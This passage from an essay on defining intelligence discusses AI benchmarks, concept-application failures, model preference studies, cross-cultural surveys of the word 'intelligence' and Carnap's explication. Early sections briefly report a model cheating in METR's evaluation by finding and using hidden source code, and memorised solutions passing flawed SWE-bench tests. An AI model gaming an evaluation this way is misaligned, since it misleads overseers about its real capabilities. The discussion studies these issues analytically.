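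Some uncertainty remains even after a standard is chosen. A teacher who gives no marks for a copied answer still doesn't know whether the pupil could have solved the problem. Similarly, 11.3 hours may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating, and only new tests could show by how much. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

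### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, seems to avoid this problem because automatic tests check the answers. A model has to fix a fault reported in real software. The benchmark contains 500 such tasks from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were faulty. It audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and reported that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working code. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the fault report never mentions, so code that uses another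 name fails.

The audit covered about 138 problems and found flawed tests in at least 82 of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score less than 84%, slightly above the best model's score.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the problems and their solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the function's name, so it can pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail. Like Ned Block's table of conversations, it then gives the right output because somebody else worked it out earlier.

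The audit supports the measurement claim less strongly than METR's evaluation does. Everyone could agree that a repair succeeds if it works, and the tests failed to apply that standard. But the auditors could not have found the mistake from the scores alone. They also had to decide how a reasonable programmer would interpret each fault report.

### Games without instructions

A fault report at least specifies what to fix. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of simple video games that come with no instructions. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, designed the benchmark.

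The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". A short message tells a language model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

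The player therefore has to experiment. In an imaginary game of this kind, pressing a key moves a red square, and each move shortens a yellow bar at the edge. Moving the square over a cross rotates a blue shape in the corner. After a few attempts, a player might realise that the bar shows how many moves are left and that the level ends when the blue shape matches another shape across the grid. A flickering border might be irrelevant. The first level of each game is easy so players can learn the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

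Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. Testers received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games without much effort, and the foundation discarded their results.

A model's score for a level is roughly (h/a)<sup>2</sup>, where h is the number of moves a good human player needed and a is the number the model needed. If the person needed 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. Levels the model doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count more than earlier ones.

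When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A later model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

Many news reports instead gave Astra's score as 99.9%. That figure comes from a different harness (the software that shows a model each picture, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember), called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records of play. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news outlets, including TNW, had compared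 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played under the standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory can matter. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% under these conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI's engineers let it keep its reasoning and summarise the record. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its point about memory is reasonable, since the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, because the standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

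Scores under the standard harness have continued to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%.

### Whether the player needs a stake

In these games, GPT-6 Astra works out without being told that the yellow bar matters and the flickering border doesn't. It has no evident stake in winning, so this is evidence against the claim that a system needs a stake to pick out relevant facts.

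The methods ARC Prize describes Astra using are all forms of consequence-tracking. Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment, it could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to deal with fights and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

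In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's engineers changed the model's memory without giving it anything more to lose. Sol had scored low before the change, and the experiment showed that memory, rather than indifference, accounted for much of the gap.

When Sol cheated in METR's evaluation, it found and used hidden source code that METR's researchers never meant to be part of the task. The code was like the horse's allergy in Hubert Dreyfus's example, a decisive fact that nobody had listed among the things to consider.

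Defenders of the dependence claim have a good answer. Each game is what Jaeger and colleagues call a small world. Its designer decided what would appear on the grid and which objects would matter, and the rules are fixed. ARC Prize itself says that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The player may not know what is relevant but, unlike a bettor at a racecourse, is guaranteed that the answer is somewhere on the grid or in what the controls do.

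The model doesn't choose the goal of the game either. *ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and refers to the agent's "own intrinsic drive", but a player who would rather make patterns with the red square scores nothing. Success depends on working out the designer's goal, which a player can do without asking whether that goal is worth having.

The games may also have been more familiar to Astra than they look. The foundation believes training on similar puzzles raised models' scores on its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in a puzzle although the prompt didn't explain the code. A developer could likewise train a model on large numbers of invented games. To limit this, the foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them quite different from the public ones, but outsiders can't check everything a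 company uses in training.

Even so, the results count against the claim that finding unlisted relevant facts always requires a stake. A defender can say that a stake becomes necessary only in larger and more open situations, but then needs to explain where the boundary lies. Until recently, a game with no instructions would have been a plausible boundary.

### Work that no program can mark

Research is more open than any of these games, since a researcher has to judge which questions and results are interesting. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar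 outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of the papers that human researchers submit. But METR later found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) covers a wider range of tasks relevant to AI research. Some of these tasks required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their performance on coding kept improving.

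Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that most benchmarks hide this weakness. Their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. He points to internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied.

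The dependence claim could explain this pattern. Someone who cares about a question may notice that nobody learned anything from an experiment, even though it ran correctly, while an agent that doesn't care might write up the result anyway.

However, the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that models have had far more feedback on their code than on their choice of research questions. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes years to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction. Human researchers need feedback too. A doctoral student may care passionately about her subject and still propose dull experiments until supervisors and referees have rejected enough of them.

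Researchers could compare these explanations by training a model on many expert verdicts about research ideas and then testing it on new ones. If it learned to pick good ideas, that would suggest the earlier failures came from a lack of feedback. If it kept failing, the dependence claim would become more plausible, though the experts' verdicts might also be too inconsistent to learn from. The test would still depend on somebody's standard, as METR's study did when it counted an evaluation as "useful" if METR's staff found it useful.

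### Concepts that models define but cannot apply

AI systems also fail in some ways that people rarely do. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often could not use them. For example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill a gap in a poem with this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When then asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

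The researchers tested whether the models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An examiner can judge a student's understanding from a few questions because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so there is usually no need to test both. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, an examiner learns much less about them from the same questions.

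The researchers found the failures by asking further questions, as Alan Turing's imaginary examiner did, and the failures made the models less effective. Legg and Hutter said this would happen if understanding affects performance, so the result does not clearly favour critics who say that models produce words without understanding. It is a good reason to test whether a system can apply a concept as well as define it. But it provides little evidence about Searle's machine, which would have passed the further questions too.

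These failures may also be less common in current models. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples of a concept and then, separately, to judge their own examples. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, but o3-mini, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering, very rarely did. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, writes down the rules of an unfamiliar game and then plays by them efficiently, although applying the rules of a game is different from applying a rhyme scheme.

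### Models with consistent preferences

None of these results shows directly whether anything matters to a model. Some researchers have looked for evidence in models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving money or saving people from an illness, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

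They then tested how well a single set of utilities could explain each model's choices. Their formula allows for some inconsistency by treating the utility of each outcome as varying around an average:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ<sup>2</sup> (sigma squared) measures how much the utility varies. Φ (phi) is the function that turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and each has a variance of 1/2, the formula predicts that the model will choose A about 84% of the time.

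The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a laptop to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a laptop. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

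In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can change the results. They noted that Mazeika and colleagues had made models choose one of two options. When GPT-4o could also give a neutral answer, its apparent ranking of lives by nationality mostly disappeared. A forced choice can make a very slight tendency look like a firm preference. Even a person who thinks all lives are equal would have to name someone if a form had no neutral option.

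Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The models could move around a virtual environment and choose conversation topics, and the researchers added costs and rewards to some choices. Stated preferences often matched behaviour, more so in some models than in others. But the models answered questions about their own wellbeing inconsistently when the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning.

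Even if later studies removed these weaknesses and found a model whose preferences stayed the same however anyone asked, its choices would not show that any outcome was good or bad for it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency can be described as maximising the average value of a utility function. Their theorem is about the pattern of choices, not wellbeing. A spreadsheet that ranks holidays by price, cheapest first, is also consistent. If Lisbon is cheaper than Rome and Rome is cheaper than Oslo, it always ranks Lisbon above Oslo, but the spreadsheet is no better off when a family goes to Lisbon.

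Inconsistent choices don't show that the chooser has nothing at stake either. EVR could spend hours unable to choose a restaurant, but losing all his money was still bad for him.

Language models may also choose consistently because they learn from text by people who have preferences. A model that is good at predicting what such people would choose may be consistent whether or not anything matters to it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but said that the options worth the most points would cause them pain. Several models gave up points when the pain was described as severe enough, although the researchers did nothing to cause it. The models may have avoided those options because people in the texts they learned from avoid pain.

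A defender of *AI Wellbeing* could reply that this standard is too strict. On one theory, a being fares well to the extent that it gets what it wants. If wanting something only takes stable dispositions to choose and plan, then a model with consistent preferences that affect its plans might already fare well or badly. People who think wellbeing requires conscious feeling, or a body that has to keep itself alive, will want different evidence. More data on the model's choices would not settle which of these theories is right.

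## How people and experts use the word

The definitional claim is about what "intelligence" means, and asking the people who use a word is a good way to find out its meaning, although Alan Turing thought it absurd to decide by opinion poll whether machines can think. If "intelligence" implies understanding, caring or judging goals, this should show in how people describe intelligent behaviour and in which machines they call intelligent.

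### Lists of intelligent behaviour

In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), the psychologist Robert Sternberg reported three experiments, which he and his colleagues published as a journal article in 1981. They asked people in a college library, at a supermarket entrance and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence and unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and a new group of laypeople then rated how typical each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person.

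The researchers used factor analysis, which groups together items that people rate in similar ways, and found three groups in the laypeople's ratings:

- practical problem solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well
- social competence, such as admitting mistakes, accepting others for what they are and showing interest in the world at large

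The experts' ratings produced similar groups. The first two fit the effectiveness view well. The third is broader, although much of it could serve almost any goal. Interest in the world at large comes closest to having a stake, and accepting others for what they are sounds more like a moral quality than a skill.

Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, took such results to support the psychologist Ulric Neisser's proposal that people call someone intelligent to the extent that she resembles an ideal they have in mind. If he was right, she can lack some of the listed qualities and still count. A brilliant engineer who never admits a mistake can still be intelligent, just as a penguin is still a bird though it can't fly. The ideal includes social competence, but that doesn't show that everything intelligent must have it.

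### What experts count

In September 1984, Snyderman and Rothman mailed a questionnaire to 1,020 members of scholarly organisations, mostly in psychology and education, and 661 completed it (*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, 1987). In one question, Snyderman and Rothman listed 13 descriptions and asked the experts to tick every one they considered an important element of intelligence. The table gives nine of the descriptions.

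| Element | Share of experts who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Abstract thinking or reasoning | 99.3% |
| Problem-solving ability | 97.7% |
| Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96% |
| Memory | 80.5% |
| Adaptation to one's environment | 77.2% |
| Creativity | 59.6% |
| Sensory acuity | 24.4% |
| Goal-directedness | 24% |
| Achievement motivation | 18.9% |

The low figure for goal-directedness is compatible with the view that intelligence is effectiveness at reaching goals. Goal-directedness is a tendency to pursue goals, whereas the effectiveness view is about the ability to reach them. A gifted mathematician who rarely works still has that ability.

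The figures are stronger evidence against the idea that caring about results is part of intelligence. In another question, the same experts rated how much personal characteristics matter to performance on intelligence tests, from 1 (little importance) to 4 (very important). Achievement motivation averaged 2.87. Most of the experts therefore seem to have thought that motivation affects scores but is not part of what the tests are meant to measure. This fits the experiments in which psychologists raised people's scores by paying them.

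The questionnaire did not list understanding, concern or good judgement about goals. The experts could write in anything they thought was missing, but no single addition came from more than 2% of them. This is limited evidence that they thought these qualities unnecessary for intelligence, because people rarely add much to a list that someone else has drawn up. The experts were also thinking about human beings, all of whom understand some things and have a stake in their own lives. They may not have mentioned requirements that everybody meets, just as hardly anyone describing a good driver would mention being awake. A survey about people therefore can't show that understanding and caring are optional for machines.

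Snyderman and Rothman asked experts whether psychologists and educators had reached a consensus on which kinds of behaviour to label "intelligent". Fifty-three per cent thought they had, and 39.5% thought they hadn't.

### Intelligence, wisdom and creativity

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished skill at reaching goals from the wisdom to choose good ones. Sternberg's 1985 experiments tested how far other people separate the two. He first asked professors in four fields and residents of New Haven to list behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. A larger group of professors and 30 more residents then rated each behaviour from 1 to 9 for how typical it was of each ideal. Each field had its own list of more than 100 behaviours, which its professors rated for an ideal person in that field.

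The table shows how closely the ratings were correlated. A correlation of 1 means the ratings for two qualities rise exactly in step, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together.

| Group | People | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 65 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Business professors | 70 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
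| Philosophy professors | 65 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Physics professors | 85 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| New Haven residents | 30 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The residents usually saw behaviour typical of an intelligent person as typical of a wise one too. In a later experiment, 40 residents read 54 invented letters of recommendation and rated the intelligence and wisdom of the people described. One letter said that a man called Gerald could grasp complex situations, was good at solving problems and valued well-presented ideas. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.94, so the residents hardly separated intelligence from wisdom when they judged particular people.

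Much of the overlap between wisdom and intelligence comes from reasoning, so it may not show that ordinary speakers include judgement of ends in intelligence. When 40 Yale students grouped typical behaviours they thought would go together in one person, problem solving and a logical mind were among the strongest items for both qualities. The items specific to wisdom included fairness, concern for others, listening to advice, taking the long view and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth". These are much closer to judging which goals are worth having, and Sternberg concluded that an intelligent person does not necessarily have this kind of sagacity.

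Another experiment suggests that the two words apply to different people. Thirty adults rated themselves on the behaviours and took several tests. Those whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal of intelligence tended to do better on a nonverbal intelligence test, with a correlation of 0.48. For the ideal of wisdom, the correlation with the same test was −0.01. Thirty people are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large.

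The philosophers were the only group to link intelligence more closely with creativity than with wisdom. They put great weight on following complex arguments and finding subtle mistakes in them. Comparisons between fields are rough because each field rated its own list. Still, a philosopher who says "intelligence" already includes judging ends can't assume her colleagues use the word that way.

### Words in other languages

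The people in these surveys were Americans describing an English word. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reviews studies of similar words elsewhere, and many of those words cover more than reasoning. Chewa adults in Zambia, for example, emphasised social responsibility, cooperation and obedience. In Zimbabwe, the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly with other people.

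Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg studied conceptions of intelligence in Taiwan in 1997 and found five factors. One was a general cognitive factor much like the one Western tests measure. The others were interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (which includes knowing oneself), intellectual self-assertion (roughly, knowing when to show one's ability) and intellectual self-effacement (roughly, knowing when to hide it). But a 1994 study of Chinese conceptions found only nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. Sternberg and Kaufman suggest that the results may differ because the studies sampled different people, used different methods or were done at different times. The difference is a reason not to assume that there is a single Chinese concept of intelligence.

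*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko and colleagues, 2001) examined four Luo words in a village in rural Kenya. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skill, *luoro* respect and responsibility, *paro* practical thinking, and *winjo* comprehension. Peers, teachers and other adults rated children on these qualities. The ratings pointed to two underlying abilities, one cognitive and the other social and emotional. Only the ratings of *rieko* correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with school results in English and mathematics.

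Whether the Luo think intelligence includes respect depends on which word or words one translates as "intelligence". The Luo concept looks fairly similar to the English one if only *rieko* counts, but it is much broader if all four words do.

Robert Serpell found that the Chewa word *nzelu* covers roughly what English divides between "wisdom", "cleverness" and "responsibility". According to *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his book by Hunger for Culture, he cautioned readers against treating the word as equivalent to "intelligence". Chewa speakers contrast *-chenjela*, which is close to cleverness, with *-tumikila*, which is closer to being responsible and willing to serve. The full meaning of *nzelu* seems to include both.

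Suppose a quick-witted girl can talk her way out of any chore. An English speaker could call her highly intelligent. A Chewa speaker could agree that she is clever but deny that she has *nzelu* in the full sense, without contradicting the English speaker. Similarly, the French word *fleuve* means a river that flows into the sea. A French speaker who says the Marne isn't a *fleuve*, because it joins the Seine, is not disagreeing with an English speaker who calls it a river.

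*Nzelu* therefore seems to mean something broader than "intelligence". Its use shows that people can include social responsibility in the meaning of one of their main words for a good mind, but it doesn't show that the English word includes it too. Chewa speakers can also express cleverness without responsibility, so they have the narrower idea as well.

It is also unclear how much these broader words would help the meaning view. None of the studies suggests that a being must have a stake in order to reason. Responsibility has more to do with goals, but an obedient child carries out goals that adults have chosen for her. Critics who want intelligent machines to question their instructions want nearly the opposite of obedience. The Confucian tradition supports them better because, according to Sternberg and Kaufman, its account of intelligence emphasises benevolence and doing what is right.

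Conceptions of intelligence can also differ within one city. In San Jose, California, Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg found in 1993 that Latino parents tended to emphasise social competence, while Asian and Anglo parents, like the teachers, put more weight on cognitive skills. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' conception, the better its children ranked at school. Sternberg and Kaufman attribute this to teachers rewarding children who grew up with the same idea of intelligence as their own. If they are right, the rankings depend on whose standard the school applies and do not show that the teachers' idea is correct.

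### What people call AI

Questions about machines avoid one weakness of these surveys, because a machine may lack the understanding and concern that all people have. In a January 2025 Elon University survey of 500 Americans who use language models, 49% said the model they used was smarter than they were.

In an experiment published in 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people to rate how much a language model had various mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a set of questions after seeing a model's advice. Ratings for intelligence, which included reasoning and planning, formed a separate dimension from ratings for experience, which included emotions and consciousness. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience tended to follow it less.

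Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience existed by 2024. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The samples differ from Elon University's, but together the results suggest that many Americans will call a machine smart while doubting that it feels anything. If they also thought that having a stake required feeling, their usage would count against the claim that intelligence requires a stake by definition, at least as a claim about how they use the word.

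Researchers are more divided about understanding. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language processing. About half (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The figure was 67% for models that also learn from other material, such as images. The question was about what such models could ever do. Opinions may have changed a good deal since.

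None of these questions quite tests the definitional claim, because someone who calls a chatbot smart may be speaking loosely. The phrase "artificial intelligence" already contains the word "intelligence", and people buy "smart" light bulbs without thinking that the bulbs have minds.

A better survey would describe a program that solves every kind of problem better than people do and ask whether it is really intelligent. One group of participants would also read that the program has no idea what its words refer to, a second that nothing matters to it, and a third that it never questions its goals. If only the first group denied that the program was intelligent, the definitional claim would be right about content but wrong about stake and judgement of ends. Some participants might not believe that a program without understanding could perform so well, so the researchers would need to check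 that they had accepted the description.

### What usage can settle

Surveys like these can establish what people mean by a word. *The Concept of intelligence* (Sternberg, 2012) distinguishes this from what intelligence is, noting that everyone has a conception of intelligence but nobody knows for certain what it is. Snyderman and Rothman similarly wrote that agreement among their experts could inform public debate but could not settle questions of fact.

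Agreement between experts and laypeople adds less support than it seems to because, as Sternberg notes, psychologists' theories come largely from the ordinary conceptions of intelligence they already had. If those conceptions leave something out, the theories and the tests based on them may too.

Usage also doesn't decide which concept a science should adopt, since scientists can replace an everyday concept with one that serves their purposes better. In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a law requiring the inspection of "fish oil" applied to whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law applied. The jurors may well have been right about what most New Yorkers meant by "fish". But zoologists had no reason to adopt that meaning, because classing whales as mammals let them predict that whales breathe air and suckle their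 young.

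## What a definition must settle before it is applied to machines

Everyday usage of "intelligence" gives no clear answer in the cases people argue about, so anyone who wants to say whether a machine is intelligent needs to replace the vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication and used the zoologists' concept of fish as an example.

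### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap set out four criteria for explications in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which Chen quotes. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though the two may differ considerably. It should be exact, so that scientists can connect it precisely with their other concepts. It should be fruitful, helping scientists state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap thought simplicity mattered least, and used it mainly to choose between equally fruitful concepts.

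Temperature meets these criteria well. A thermometer agrees with most everyday judgements of warm and cold, though a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Physicists accepted that mismatch and gained a number that appears in laws about gases and melting. Carnap warned that a number is not enough. Some psychologists had defined quantities exactly, by describing a test, and then dropped them because they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else.

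The criteria can conflict. Chen considers the psychologist Edwin Boring's proposal that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition is exact and has been fruitful in research on people, partly because people who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others. But babies and dogs can't take the tests, so we can't use the definition to judge their intelligence. A developer could also train a machine on each part of the test separately, and its high score would then be little evidence of what else it can do.

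Carnap also noticed that people who argued about probability were often trying to make different concepts precise. A detective who says the butler probably did it means that the evidence supports it. A gambler who says a six has a probability of one in six means that sixes come up that often in the long run. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. The dispute about intelligence may be partly like this, with Searle asking about understanding and Legg and Hutter asking about performance.

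### Wang's definition and its critics

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) applies Carnap's criteria to AI. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how researchers should use it and gives them something to build. He argues that to be similar enough to ordinary usage, a working definition must cover normal human beings, leave room for animals and aliens, and exclude a program that merely sorts a list. To be exact, it must not rely on words such as "mind", "wisdom" or "consciousness" without defining them first.

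Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which is close to the effectiveness view. Wang objects that this definition doesn't specify which problems require intelligence. If all problems require it, every computer program is AI. If the only problems that require it are those that only people can solve, a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a program solves it.

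Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". An emergency nurse works under these conditions. New patients arrive while she is treating others, some have illnesses she has never seen, and she has to act before all the test results are back. A sorting program, by contrast, has a complete procedure and enough time to finish it. For Wang, adapting means using past experience as well as one can, so the nurse is still adapting even if a new disease makes her experience misleading. Wang treats fixed ability, however useful, as the opposite of intelligence.

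This definition differs sharply from Legg and Hutter's on AIXI, which gets the highest score on their measure. Because AIXI can consider every possibility, it never has to manage with too few resources. Wang objects that people don't regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

The choice of definition also affects forecasts of superintelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can keep widening their lead over people. If it is a set of general principles for coping with limited knowledge, as Wang believes, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people do without having a higher kind of intelligence.

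In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on Wang's paper, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more than it does in Wang's account, as it does when people talk about animals and human experts. This seems right, since it would be odd to call a system highly intelligent if it kept adapting sensibly but never succeeded at anything.

Peter Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that Wang's definition is not exact, because its key terms need two and a half pages of explanation. He also thinks the field benefits from many working definitions. Using several definitions suits a research field, where one group can study learning while another builds chess programs. But someone who claims that a machine is more intelligent than a person needs to apply the same definition to both.

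### Six choices

Before anyone can apply a definition of intelligence to a machine, it has to answer six questions:

1. Does only behaviour count, or also the process that produces it?
2. Whose goals does the test use, and how much does each task count?
3. Does the definition reward skill, or efficiency in acquiring skill?
4. Which costs count, and how much outside help may the system have?
5. Must the system have content, a stake or judgement of ends?
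6. What observation would show that it has whatever the definition requires?

Recent proposals differ on these questions. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which ranks systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled adults. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of mental work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that the framework judges capabilities because researchers knew little about the processes inside AI systems, and that Morris's group was willing to include processes if that changed. A system at the "Competent" level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), no system had reached that level when Morris's group was writing.

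In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI had become generally intelligent. Their starting definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They point out that people judge each other's understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and say machines should be judged the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they consider three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two.

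The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with Block's objection that a stored table would also pass. He added that it is reasonable to judge machines differently. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they shouldn't rely on a glance if they know that convincing imitations exist. Similarly, knowing that someone has a human brain makes her answers better evidence of intelligence. This is a good point about evidence, but it doesn't show that what happens inside a language model is unintelligent. Researchers can look for further evidence in a model's internal states, as they did with the network that learned Othello.

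In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus similarly objects that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence and that people mistake ever better approximations for the real thing. A critic who says this needs to explain how to recognise the real thing.

The choice of goals and weights can be easy to miss. In "A Definition of AGI", published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues required an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, speed and storing long-term memories, and made each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Weighting the abilities equally is still a choice. A system that scored 100% on the other nine and zero on storing long-term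 memories would get 90% overall, but an employer who needs someone to remember last week's decisions might consider the zero more important than the overall score.

A definition must also settle whether intelligence includes the ability to do physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine goes into an ordinary American home and makes coffee. The *Nature* commentary calls the demand for a body a bias towards human beings. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story found this puzzling because the commentary defines general intelligence by what human beings can do, and some of that involves movement.

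In 2024, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai tried to bring together psychologists' and computer scientists' definitions of intelligence, and defined it as the maximum capacity to achieve new goals. They concluded that current AI showed mainly "achievement" or "expertise", which result from training on similar tasks. A model that passes a law exam after seeing thousands of old questions would be an example. The *Nature* commentary argues that speed of learning does not matter, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed one. But a coach would probably think the faster learner more gifted, so the example shows that the two players are equally skilled and leaves open whether they are equally intelligent.

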